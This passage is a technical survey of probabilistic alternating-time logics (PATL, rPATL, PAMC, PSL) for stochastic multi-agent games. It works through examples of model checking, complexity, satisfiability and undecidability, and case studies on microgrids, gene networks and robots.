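Suppose the controller of the railway gate is trying to keep the train out and has only two ways to refuse a request. If it uses the signal, the train misreads it as permission with probability 0.1 and otherwise goes back to *away*. If it closes the line, the train gets through before the line closes with probability 0.2, and otherwise it stays closed for good. In *away*, the train can wait or ask. The next table shows the highest probability of getting through within k steps that the train can guarantee.

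| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from *asking* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| from *away* | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

When little time remains, the signal is the controller's better option. In round 3, for instance, it gives the train a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 of getting through, while closing the line gives 0.2. From round 5 on, closing the line is better, because the train can ask repeatedly and the signal would give it 0.271 or more. The value in both states stays at 0.2 in further rounds, so ⟨⟨train⟩⟩[F through]≥0.2 is true and ⟨⟨train⟩⟩[F through]≥0.25 is false.

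In turn-based games with a reachability goal, both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless. Comparing the game's value with the threshold therefore gives the right answer for all four comparison operators (<, ≤, > and ≥).

### Computing the value when agents move at once

If the agents choose simultaneously, the program has to solve a small matrix game in each state and each round, rather than just take a maximum or minimum, as Parker explains. The rows are the coalition's moves, the columns are the opponents' moves, and each entry is the expected value of the next state. Linear programming gives the value of the game and the probabilities with which the coalition should pick its moves.

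In the pursuit game, the entries are 1 where the picks match and xₖ₋₁ where they differ. The value of this matrix is (1 + xₖ₋₁)/2, so the program computes 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. The program therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Chen and colleagues stop when no state's value changes by more than a small ε between rounds, which is common practice in probabilistic model checking. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the pursuit game stops after 20 rounds, at a value just below 1. A program that compared this value with the threshold in ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩[F caught]≥1 would wrongly report that the formula is false.

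The error can be much larger. If a system reaches its goal with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step and otherwise stays where it is, the true value is 1, but the first round changes the computed value by only 10⁻⁷, so the program stops immediately with an answer close to 0. Parker mentions *interval iteration*, developed for turn-based games, as a way to improve accuracy and convergence.

Running more rounds of value iteration is not always practical. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2010) proves that value iteration can need a doubly exponential number of rounds to give a useful approximation for a game with simultaneous moves. The number can be exponential even when the game has only one undecided state.

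Merging the coalition into one player also lets its members correlate their random choices, which the definition of PATL does not allow. Brice and colleagues describe this mismatch. It makes no difference in turn-based games, because the coalition there has an optimal strategy that needs no randomness.

### When the value equals the threshold

⟨⟨A⟩⟩[ψ]≥r is true if the value is above r and false if it is below r. If the value equals r, the formula is true only if A has a strategy that achieves the value. Zhang and Pang show that such a strategy always exists for "next", for "release" and for goals with a deadline. For "until" without a deadline, a coalition in a simultaneous-move game may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the value.

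Chen and Lu handle this case incorrectly. One of their lemmas treats "at least r" as "more than r" because, they argue, coalitions can in general only approach the value. The pursuit game is a counterexample. The value of "next caught" is exactly 1/2, and tossing a fair coin achieves it, so the formula with the bound ≥0.5 is true, but under the lemma it would be false.

### What the complexity results cover

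For turn-based games, deciding whether a coalition can reach a goal with at least a given probability is in NP ∩ co-NP. An optimal deterministic and memoryless strategy for the coalition is a short proof of a "yes" answer. Once that strategy is fixed, only the opponents have choices left, and a program can compute their best reply in polynomial time. An optimal strategy for the opponents proves a "no" answer in the same way. Chen and colleagues extend the bound to all of PATL on turn-based games, if a deadline of k steps counts as k symbols of input.

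*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) describes the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm as a major open problem even for this class. However, some results go beyond membership in NP ∩ co-NP. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) studies games about long-run averages, which include reachability games as a special case, and gives a polynomial algorithm when the number of chance states is fixed. It also cites work on solving the turn-based version in deterministic quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial.

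None of this carries over to simultaneous moves, where the value can be irrational even if all probabilities in the game are simple fractions. Consider a game with one undecided state, in which two players each pick left or right:

- If the picks differ, the first player wins.
- If both pick right, the first player loses.
- If both pick left, the first player loses with probability 1/2, and otherwise they play again.

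If x is the value, the entries of the matrix are x/2 for left-left, 0 for right-right and 1 for the other two. Solving the matrix game gives x = 1/(2 − x/2), or x² − 4x + 2 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is x = 2 − √2, about 0.586. A program may have to work with roots to compare such a value with a threshold. *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024) notes that the exact comparison is at least as hard as the *square-root sum problem*, the problem of comparing a sum of square roots with a given number.

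Chen and Lu's own complexity bound is for simultaneous-move games. They place PATL model checking in the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with a subroutine for problems in NP ∩ co-NP. The bound depends on a 2006 theorem about whether the value lies within ε of a given number, but such an approximation cannot settle cases where the value is very close to the threshold r. The algorithm they sketch also answers "yes" only if the value lies between r and r + 2ε, so for small ε it would wrongly reject a coalition that does much better than required.

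Later papers give weaker bounds, and only for approximating the value. *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* lists PSPACE as the earlier bound for parity goals, which cover everything PATL* can express about a path. It improves this to TFNP[NP], the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time with an NP subroutine. The same bound was already known for reachability goals. Citing NP ∩ co-NP for PATL only on turn-based games is therefore safer.

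### rPATL: adding costs and rewards

Engineers often care about time, energy or money as well as probability. Chen and colleagues therefore define rPATL, which adds expected rewards to PATL on turn-based games. Each state has a non-negative reward, and a path's reward is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits until it reaches a target. For example, a formula can express that sensor 1 can keep the expected energy use below 75 millijoules whatever the other sensors do.

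The definition must also cover paths that never reach the target. The operator has three versions, which count the reward of such a path as zero, as infinite, or as whatever the path collects. Chen and colleagues show how much this choice matters with a small example. It amounts to a game in which a player earns 1 unit per round and then chooses whether to stop, which reaches the target, or continue. Continuing carries a 0.1 probability that the game ends without reaching the target.

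| Reward if the path misses the target | Best strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| zero | continue eight times, then stop | 9 · 0.9⁸, about 3.9 |
| infinite | always continue | infinite |
| the amount collected | always continue | 10 |

The infinite version suits goals such as minimising the time until an algorithm finishes, since one that never finishes should count as infinitely slow. In the zero version, the player needs memory because it must know how much it could lose. The best memoryless strategy stops with probability 1/9 in each round and earns only 25/9, or about 2.8. The amount a player must track can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Model checking for the whole of rPATL is therefore in NEXP ∩ co-NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP ∩ co-NP. Without the zero version, it is in NP ∩ co-NP. Model checking for rPATL*, which allows any linear-time goal under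 the probability operator, is 2EXPTIME-complete.

Two further extensions of rPATL concern limited resources. One limits the reward that a path may collect before it reaches the goal, which rules out strategies that use few resources on average but occasionally use very many. The other gives every agent a price and expresses that some coalition within a given budget can reach the goal.

### A case study: sharing electricity

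Chen and colleagues implemented rPATL in PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM. One of their case studies is a published scheme for managing electricity demand in a *microgrid*, a neighbourhood that generates its own power.

In each time step, a manager contacts a random household, which may have a task to run, such as a load of washing. The chance that it has one follows a daily demand curve, and each task lasts one to four steps. The cost of running a task for one step equals the number of tasks then running, so the total cost grows with the square of that number. If the cost is below an agreed limit, the household starts its task at once. Otherwise, it starts the task with an agreed probability. Simulations by the scheme's designers had shown that this lowers peak demand and total cost if every household follows the rule.

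Chen and colleagues examined what happens if some households do not comply. They modelled two to seven households over three days of 16 steps each, and defined a household's benefit in a step as the number of its running tasks divided by the cost. They first chose the agreed probability that works best when everyone complies. Then they let coalitions of different sizes ignore the limit and computed the highest expected benefit per member that each coalition could guarantee.

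Single households and small coalitions that ignored the limit did better than any larger coalition could, so the scheme rewards cheating. The simulations could not show this because every simulated household followed the rule. Chen and colleagues then let the manager cancel one task per step whenever the cost exceeds the limit. With this change, the benefit was highest when all households cooperated, and small coalitions no longer gained from breaking the rule.

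The size of the model grows exponentially with the number of households, as the running times on a PC with 32 GB of memory show:

| Households | States | Transitions | Building the model | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 743,904 | 2,145,120 | 14.5 s | 61.9 s |
| 6 | 2,384,369 | 7,260,756 | 55.0 s | 221.7 s |
| 7 | 6,241,312 | 19,678,246 | 210.7 s | 1,054.8 s |

The team could not analyse more than seven households, so the result does not show how large a coalition would still profit from cheating in a real neighbourhood. The first version of PRISM-games also did not support models in which several players move at once. Parker reports that later versions do, and that turn-based models turned out to suit some earlier examples poorly.

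### Opponents with a known pattern of behaviour

PATL evaluates each strategy against the worst possible reply. Bulling and Jamroga (2009), in *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, consider this too pessimistic when opponents are friendly, indifferent or badly informed. In their logic, pATL, a formula names a prediction of how the opponents will behave. The formula is true if the coalition has a strategy that succeeds with probability at least p when the opponents behave as predicted. The coalition's strategies are deterministic and memoryless.

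One of their examples has the same structure as a single round of the pursuit game. If the evader is known to go right seven times out of ten, the pursuer can go right and succeed with probability 0.7, whereas the guarantee in PATL is only 0.5. The 0.7 depends on the prediction being correct. If the evader notices the pattern and starts going left, a pursuer that always goes right never catches it.

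Bulling and Jamroga define two kinds of prediction. A *behavioural* prediction gives the probability of each move in each state, so the opponents draw a new move whenever they return to a state. A *mixed* prediction gives a probability to each deterministic memoryless strategy, so the opponents draw one strategy at the start and keep to it. In the pursuit game, suppose the evader tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right, and the pursuer always goes left. If the evader tosses the coin in every round, the pursuer eventually catches it with probability 1. If it tosses the coin only once, it will always go left or always go right, and the probability of a catch is 1/2.

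If a mixed prediction gives every reply a positive probability, a strategy for a goal without nested coalition operators succeeds with probability 1 exactly when it guarantees the goal in the sense of ATL. This equivalence fails for behavioural predictions, and the evader's repeated coin tosses are a counterexample.

Behavioural predictions are easier to check than mixed ones, even though their mathematics involves infinitely many possible paths. Once the program has fixed the opponents' probabilities in each state, only the coalition has choices left. Model checking then takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, and the problem is P-complete. For mixed predictions, the program must add up the probabilities of all the opponents' strategies against which the coalition succeeds, and there can be exponentially many. Bulling and Jamroga show that this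 problem is in PSPACE and at least as hard as deciding whether most truth assignments satisfy a propositional formula.

### Sharing out responsibility

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) use worst-case probabilities like those in PATL to divide responsibility for an event after it has happened. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with 0.6. The cars avoid a crash if at least one stops.

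For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep that group's actual behaviour fixed and compute the lowest crash probability the other cars could achieve.

| Cars whose behaviour stays fixed | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12 |
| first | 0.6 |
| second | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

They divide the responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that adds the agents one at a time and averages each agent's contribution over all possible orders. If the first car comes first, it raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, a contribution of 0.48. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, a contribution of 0.8. Its share is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work, so its decision not to use them made a bigger difference. The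 two shares add up to 0.88. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, since that would have been the probability of a crash even if both had braked.

Mu and Najib add an operator for these shares to a version of PATL with rewards, in which every goal has a deadline and strategies are randomised but memoryless. Model checking for this logic is in PSPACE. They present the shares as a measure of causal influence and do not claim to formalise moral responsibility.

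## The probabilistic alternating-time mu-calculus: a bound on the probability at each step

PATL puts its threshold on the whole run. The probabilistic alternating-time mu-calculus (PAMC) puts the threshold on a single step and uses fixed points to repeat the one-step test. It extends the alternating-time mu-calculus (AMC) in the same way that PATL extends ATL. Fu Song and colleagues introduced PAMC in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues give the full account. Their aim was a logic for stochastic games in which satisfiability is decidable. Its formulas take the following forms:

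φ ::= p | ¬φ | Z | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | μZ.φ | νZ.φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X φ]⋈r | ⟦A⟧[X φ]⋈r

Here ⋈ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X φ]⋈r means the same as in PATL. Memory makes no difference to this operator, because it concerns only the next move.

The operator ⟦A⟧ reverses the quantifiers. ⟦A⟧[X φ]⋈r is true if, for every strategy of A, the other agents have a reply that makes the probability of X φ satisfy ⋈ r. ⟦A⟧ can express what A cannot do, since ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X φ]≥r is equivalent to ⟦A⟧[X φ]<r.

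On a Markov chain nobody has a choice, so the operator needs no coalition and becomes [X φ]⋈r. PAMC then reduces to PμTL, a probabilistic version of the modal mu-calculus that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2015. On an ordinary game structure, the threshold ≥1 gives AMC, because the coalition gains nothing from randomising. If a randomised choice forces the next state into a set with probability 1, so does every move it may produce.

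As in AMC, each variable must lie under an even number of negations, so that enlarging Z never removes states from φ. This rule works in PAMC if each < and ≤ also counts as a negation, since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X φ]≤r is equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X ¬φ]≥1−r. Otherwise the rule would allow μZ.[X Z]<1, which has no fixed point in a model with a single state that loops forever. If Z is empty, the probability of moving into Z is 0 and the state satisfies [X Z]<1, but if Z contains the state, the probability is 1 and the state does not satisfy the formula.

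### Three chains

Three small Markov chains show how a bound on each step differs from a bound on the whole run.

In the first chain, a machine keeps working with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise breaks down for good. The PAMC formula νZ.(working ∧ [X Z]≥0.9) only limits the risk of a breakdown at each step to 10%, so it is true while the machine works. The computation starts with both states and removes *broken* in the first round. It keeps *working*, because the next state is *working* again with probability 0.9. The machine keeps working for ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and for ever with probability 0, so the PATL formulas [G working]≥0.9 and [G working]>0 are both false.

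In the second chain, a message must make two hops, each succeeding with probability 0.9. If a hop fails, the message is lost. The formula μZ.(delivered ∨ [X Z]≥0.9) is true at the start, because the computation adds *delivered*, then the state before the last hop, then the first state. But the message arrives with probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, so [F delivered]≥0.9 is false. With twenty hops, the PAMC formula would still be true, although the message would arrive with probability about 0.12.

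In the third chain, a sender retries until it succeeds, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. The message arrives with probability 1, so [F delivered]≥1 is true. The PAMC formula from the second chain is false here. Its computation starts with the set {*delivered*}, and from *trying* the next state is *delivered* with probability 0.5, which is below 0.9. The chance of staying in *trying* does not count, because *trying* is not yet in the set. If it did count, the formula would also be true of a sender that never succeeds.

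Zhang and colleagues call the round in which a state enters a least fixed point its *rank*. In the second chain, *delivered* has rank 1 and the starting state has rank 3. The formula μZ.(goal ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X Z]≥r) is true in a state if A can make the rank drop with probability at least r at this step and at every later one until it reaches the goal. From a state of rank k, A can therefore reach the goal with probability at least rᵏ⁻¹. For the second chain, this bound is 0.9², which equals the exact probability. The third chain fails the one-step test because half of its attempts make no progress, and the test does not distinguish a harmless delay from a fatal error.

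Neither kind of bound can replace the other, and PAMC and PATL are in fact incomparable.

### The pursuit game, one step at a time

In the pursuit game, the formula

μZ.(caught ∨ ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩[X Z]≥1)

is false in *free*. The computation starts with {caught}, and the pursuer can guarantee a catch in the next round with probability 1/2 at most, so it never adds *free*. The PATL formula ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩[F caught]≥1 is true in the same state, because the pursuer can toss a fair coin in every round.

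If the threshold is 1/2 instead of 1, the PAMC formula is true. The evader has the opposite goal, but its step-wise formula νZ.(free ∧ ⟨⟨evader⟩⟩[X Z]≥0.5) is also true, since the evader can toss a fair coin too.

PAMC can describe the pursuer's eventual success in a different way, with two nested fixed points:

νY.μZ.(caught ∨ (⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩[X Y]≥1 ∧ ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩[X Z]>0)).

The inner fixed point requires that a catch remains possible, and the outer one requires that the pursuer always stays in states where it is. The formula is true in *free*. On a finite Markov chain, a formula of this shape is true exactly when the chain reaches the goal with probability 1, because a chain that always has a chance of reaching the goal will almost surely reach it eventually.

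In games, a formula of this shape is less reliable because different moves can satisfy its two ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ operators. Suppose a climber can wait in camp or try for the summit, and an attempt ends in a fatal fall with probability 1/2. Waiting keeps the climber safe with probability 1, and an attempt reaches the summit with positive probability. So the formula is true in camp, even though no strategy reaches the summit with probability above 1/2.

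### Model checking with matrix games

To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X φ]≥r, the program first finds the set of states where φ is true. It then solves a matrix game for every state, as for PATL, but each entry is the probability that the next state is in that set. The formula is true in a state if the value of its game is at least r.

Suppose the pursuit game takes place on muddy ground, where players slip. The matrix shows the probability of a catch in the next round.

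| | Evader goes left | Evader goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer goes left | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Pursuer goes right | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A pursuer that always goes left can guarantee a probability of only 0.3 of catching the evader. If it tosses a fair coin, it catches the evader with probability (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 when the evader goes left, and (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55 when it goes right. No other mixture guarantees more, so the value is 0.55. The program would add *free* to the pursuer's fixed point for a threshold of 0.5 but not for 0.6.

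The program computes fixed points by evaluating the formula repeatedly, as for AMC. If a μ and a ν depend on each other, it must restart the inner computation each time the outer set changes.

Model checking is simpler for PAMC than for PATL. Value iteration for PATL updates numbers each round, and these may approach the right value forever without reaching it. For PAMC, the program updates only a set of states, which can shrink or grow only finitely often. Each matrix entry is a sum of probabilities from the input, so the value of the matrix game is rational and the program can compute it exactly. The irrational values that make PATL hard on simultaneous-move games therefore cannot occur. The coalition always has a strategy that achieves the value of a matrix game, so the comparison with r is correct for both ≥ and >.

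As for PATL, the algorithm lets the members of a coalition share a coin, although the definition gives each of them a separate one.

Zhang and colleagues show that the algorithm takes time on the order of (m·ℓ)^(c·d), where m is the size of the transition function, ℓ the length of the formula, d its alternation depth and c a constant. This is polynomial when d is fixed. They also place the problem in UP ∩ co-UP, the same bound as for AMC.

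The paper's proof sketch for this second bound uses *parity games*. In a parity game, two players move a token along the edges of a graph in which each vertex has a number. The first player wins an infinite play if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even, and the second wins if it is odd. A standard construction turns a mu-calculus formula and a model into such a game. For PAMC, the first player must also name a set of next states at each one-step operator, and a matrix game determines whether the coalition can force the next state into that set with the required probability. Deciding who wins a parity game is in UP ∩ co-UP, and solving the matrix games adds only polynomial time.

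### The model checker in practice

Zhang and colleagues implemented the algorithm as ePMC-PAMC, a plugin for the probabilistic model checker ePMC, and ran it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

One of their two case studies is a model of two genes that can each be on or off. At each step, one of four rules determines how likely each gene is to be on next. The genes count as opponents that choose the rules, and six on/off treatment inputs form the coalition A. For a desired condition p, the formula is

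μY.(νZ.(p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X Z]≥r) ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩[X Y]>0).

The formula is true if the treatment has a positive chance of bringing the network into a region where p holds and where the treatment can keep the network with probability at least r at each step. Zhang and colleagues searched for the highest r that makes the formula true, to a precision of 0.001. When p is "both genes are off", they report 0.029 without treatment and 0.329 with it. Even 0.329 is a weak guarantee, since it ensures only that the probability of staying there for three steps is at least 0.329³, or about 0.04.

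These two figures can be checked against the published inputs. Without treatment, the least favourable rules turn the genes on with probabilities 0.866 and 0.783, so both stay off with probability 0.134 · 0.217, which is the reported 0.029. A treatment lowers every probability of 0.5 or more by a fixed amount, and lowering them by 0.4 gives the reported 0.329. But one of the listed treatments lowers them by 0.5. The highest probabilities of turning on are then 0.415 and 0.292, and both genes stay off with probability 0.585 · 0.708, or about 0.414. The reported 0.329 therefore seems too low. Zhang and colleagues generated the rules at random, so neither figure has any biological meaning.

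In the other case study, robots cross a grid and may disappear on the way, which represents a breakdown. The formula is meant to express that robot 1 can reach its goal cell whatever the other robots do:

νY.(μZ.(goal ∨ ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩[X Z]>0) ∧ ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩[X Y]≥1).

The formula is true in the model, but as in the climber example, this does not show how likely the robot is to arrive. Staying in a safe cell can satisfy one operator while a risky step satisfies the other.

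On a 4-by-2 grid in the case study, each additional robot multiplies the number of transitions by 48, because a robot has 12 local states and 4 moves.

| Robots | States | Transitions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 2,304 | under 1 s |
| 3 | 1,728 | 110,592 | 5 s |
| 4 | 20,736 | 5,308,416 | 378 s |
| 5 | 248,832 | 254,803,968 | out of memory |

With only two robots, the tool could handle a grid of 42 by 40 cells, which has 3,101,121 states and 49,617,936 transitions. This took 6,624 seconds, about half of it spent building the model. The number of transitions predicts the running time much better than the number of states. Two robots on a 22 by 20 grid have thirteen times as many states as four robots on the small grid but slightly fewer transitions, and the check took 411 seconds.

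### Deciding whether a formula has a model

Zhang and colleagues use a game to decide whether a PAMC formula is satisfiable. One player, the *constructor*, tries to build a model of the formula, and the other, the *spoiler*, tries to show that none exists. A position in the game is a set of formulas that must all be true in the same state of the model. The first position contains only the formula being tested.

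The constructor breaks the formulas down step by step. For "φ₁ and φ₂" it adds both parts to the set, and for "φ₁ or φ₂" it chooses one. For a fixed point, it adds the body with the whole formula in place of the variable. If the set ever contains both p and ¬p, the constructor loses.

When only one-step formulas are left to break down, the constructor has to choose probabilities for the next states. Whether two requirements conflict depends on who has to fulfil them.

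| Requirements | Satisfiable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩[X p]≥0.7 and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩[X ¬p]≥0.7 | yes | agent 1 can have one move for p and another for ¬p |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩[X p]≥0.7 and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩[X ¬p]≥0.7 | no | both agents may use their strategies at once, and 0.7 + 0.7 is more than 1 |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩[X p]≥0.5 and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩[X ¬p]≥0.5 | yes | the next state can depend on a fair coin, whatever the agents do |

A single distribution over next states must meet the requirements of two coalitions with no member in common, but if the coalitions share a member, that agent can use different moves for each requirement. The procedure therefore forms the largest possible groups of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ requirements whose coalitions do not overlap. A requirement with ⟦B⟧ joins groups whose coalitions all lie within B. The spoiler picks a group, and the constructor must find a distribution that meets all the group's thresholds. The spoiler then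 picks one of the next states, and the game continues from there. For a group of m requirements, the constructor never needs more than m + 1 different next states.

The constructor could try to cheat on a least fixed point such as μZ.(p ∨ [X Z]≥0.9) by choosing the second disjunct every time, which puts off p for ever. An automaton runs alongside the game to detect this. Combining the automaton with the game gives a parity game in which the constructor loses such plays.

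The formula is satisfiable exactly when the constructor has a winning strategy. The parity game can be exponentially large, but a program can solve it in time exponential in the length of the formula. Satisfiability for PAMC is therefore EXPTIME-complete, as it is for AMC. A winning strategy also yields a model, so every satisfiable formula has a model of at most exponential size.

The model may contain one agent more than the formula mentions, which can affect whether the formula is satisfiable. For example, suppose a formula requires that agent 1 can make neither p nor ¬p at least 50% likely. If agent 1 is the only agent, this is impossible, because either p or ¬p always has a probability of at least 1/2. If a second agent decides whether p holds, the formula is true. Zhang and colleagues leave part of the case without an extra agent to future work. An engineer with a fixed list of agents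 should therefore check that a "satisfiable" result does not depend on an agent that the system lacks.

### Why the same question is undecidable for PCTL

Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with PCTL and PATL, for which they describe satisfiability as an open problem. PATL reduces to PCTL on Markov chains. By the time their full version appeared in December 2024, Chodil and Kučera (2024) had already proved, in *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable*, that no algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula has a finite model. The journal version has the same title (Chodil and Kučera, 2026).

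It makes a difference whether models have to be finite, because some satisfiable PCTL formulas have only infinite models. An example is

[G(¬a ∧ [F a]>0)]>0.

The formula requires a positive probability that a never comes true, even though a remains possible at every step. In a finite chain, the probability of reaching a within a certain number of steps has a positive minimum over all states from which a is possible, so a path on which a always remains possible reaches it with probability 1. In an infinite chain, the probability of reaching a can shrink fast enough from step to step to leave a positive probability of never reaching it.

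The April 2024 preprint *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* had already announced the result for models of any size. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic are Highly Undecidable*, give a proof that works even if "eventually" and "always" are the only temporal operators. "Highly undecidable" means that the problem lies beyond the arithmetical hierarchy, an infinite series of ever harder undecidable problems that begins with the halting problem. Therefore, no proof system can derive exactly the valid PCTL formulas.

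Kučera (2026), in *Finite PCTL Satisfiability*, explains that a program can decide whether a PCTL formula has a model with at most n states by translating the question into arithmetic over the real numbers. A program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a finite model if there is one, but will run forever if there is none. If there were a computable upper limit on the size of the smallest model, the program could stop there and the problem would be decidable. Since the problem is undecidable, no such limit exists for PCTL. PAMC has such a limit, because its satisfiable formulas have models of at most exponential size.

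The undecidability proofs use PCTL formulas to describe a *counter machine*, a simple computer that stores whole numbers and can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. Chodil and Kučera represent each number by a pair of probabilities, each the probability that a run satisfies some goal. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, whereas a formula's finitely many propositions cannot store an arbitrarily large number.

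A single probability would not be enough to represent a number, because a model could replace one next state by several others whose probabilities have the right average but represent the wrong numbers. Chodil and Kučera therefore treat each pair of probabilities as a point in the plane and choose the points to be corners of a convex shape. Other points of the shape cannot average to a corner. The formula also forces all relevant states to have points within the shape, so the replacement states must all represent the right number.

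PAMC avoids this difficulty because it never accumulates probability over several steps. Chodil and Kučera proved undecidability even for formulas φ₁ ∧ [G φ₂]≥1 in which φ₁ and φ₂ depend only on states at most two steps away. PAMC can also express that something always holds with probability 1, and it can look two steps ahead with a formula such as [X [X p]≥0.9]≥0.9. It lacks only a way to bound the combined probability of the two steps.

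Chodil and Kučera also show that finite satisfiability is undecidable for PCTL formulas that use only "eventually" and "always", and it follows that PATL satisfiability on finite game structures is undecidable too. The reduction rewrites such a PCTL formula so that all thresholds use ≥ or > and negations stand only before propositions. It then puts ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ before every probability, so that each bound must hold for all strategies. If the new formula is true in a finite game structure, it stays true when every agent commits to one fixed move in each state, which leaves a finite Markov chain that satisfies the original formula. Conversely, any finite Markov chain that satisfies the original formula is also a game structure that satisfies the new one.

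### The satisfiability solver in practice

Zhang and colleagues implemented their decision procedure in a tool called PAMCSolver. They tested it on three formula templates that grow with a parameter n, filling in random coalitions and thresholds to get five formulas for each size. The table shows the average results for the satisfiable formulas at the largest n they report.

| Template | n | Satisfiable | Agents in the formula | States in the model | Time |
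|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 24 | 7 | 651 s |
| 2 | 5 | 5 of 5 | 22 | 15 | 600 s |
| 3 | 4 | 5 of 5 | 17 | 30 | 864 s |

The second template has n nested fixed points that alternate between μ and ν. Although the models are small, its average time rises from 3 seconds for n = 2 to 25 seconds for n = 3, 181 for n = 4 and 600 for n = 5. Building the parity game takes 580 of those 600 seconds. Zhang and colleagues describe the tool as a demonstration of feasibility and did not optimise it for speed.

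The test formulas may also include some whose fixed points don't exist, because Zhang and colleagues chose the comparison signs at random from <, ≤, ≥ and >. A fixed point need not exist when its variable is inside a < or ≤ bound.

### PAMu, a calculus about distributions

PAMC is easy to confuse with PAMu, another mu-calculus for stochastic games, defined the same year in *Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (Zhang and Pang, 2019). PAMC formulas are true or false in a state, while PAMu formulas can also describe a probability distribution over states and express that a player can enforce a property of the next distribution.

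Zhang and Pang designed PAMu for comparing games rather than for checking requirements. One state *simulates* another if, roughly, a player can enforce in the first state everything it can enforce in the second. They wanted a logic in which one state simulates another exactly when it satisfies every formula that the other satisfies.

The least fixed point of PAMu covers only goals that a player can reach in finitely many steps. Zhang and Pang note that this excludes some goals whose probability builds up over infinitely many moves. In their example, two players repeat rock-paper-scissors until one of them wins a round. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 has a 1/3 chance each of winning, losing and drawing a round, whatever the opponent does. The probability of having won within n rounds is therefore (1 − 1/3ⁿ)/2, which is 1/3 after one round and 4/9 after two. It approaches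 1/2 but does not reach it after any finite number of rounds. In PATL, the formula for winning eventually with probability at least 1/2 is true, because PATL measures probability over the whole infinite run.

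## Probabilistic Strategy Logic: named strategies and comparable probabilities

A PATL or PAMC formula can state that a coalition has a suitable strategy, but it cannot refer to that strategy again. Probabilistic Strategy Logic (PSL) names strategies, so a formula can compare how two strategies do against the same opponent. Benjamin Aminof and four colleagues introduced PSL in the 2019 paper *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* as an extension of Strategy Logic, which names strategies in the same way but covers only deterministic systems and strategies.

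PSL has three kinds of expression:

| Expression | How it is built |
|---|---|
| formula φ about the play so far | from propositions and comparisons τ₁ ≤ τ₂, using "not", "or" and the quantifier ∃x |
| arithmetic term τ | from rational numbers and probabilities Pβ(ψ), using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division |
| path formula ψ | from formulas φ, using "not", "or", "next" and "until" |

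The variable x stands for a strategy, and ∃x.φ means that φ is true for some strategy x. ∀x.φ is short for ¬∃x.¬φ. A *binding* β assigns a strategy variable to each agent. The term Pβ(ψ) is the probability that the path satisfies ψ if every agent follows the strategy that β assigns to it.

In the pursuit game, let P⟨x,y⟩(ψ) be the probability of ψ if the pursuer uses x and the evader uses y. The PATL formula ⟨⟨pursuer⟩⟩[X caught]≥0.5 then becomes

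∃x.∀y. P⟨x,y⟩(X caught) ≥ 0.5.

A binding can give two agents the same strategy, because variables are not tied to particular agents. The formula ∀x. P⟨x,x⟩(X caught) ≥ 0.5 is true in *free*. If both players independently go left with probability p, the probability of a catch is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2.

A formula can also use arithmetic on probabilities, for example to express that two events ψ₁ and ψ₂ are independent under β:

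Pβ(ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂) = Pβ(ψ₁) × Pβ(ψ₂).

The left side is the probability that both events happen, and the right side is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose the pursuer tosses a fair coin in every round. A catch in the first round has probability 1/2, and a catch within two rounds has probability 3/4. Both happen with probability 1/2, but the product is 3/8, so the events are not independent. With division, the logic can also express a conditional probability, as Pβ(ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂) × Pβ(ψ₂)⁻¹. A comparison that involves division by zero counts as false.

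### Best responses and equilibria

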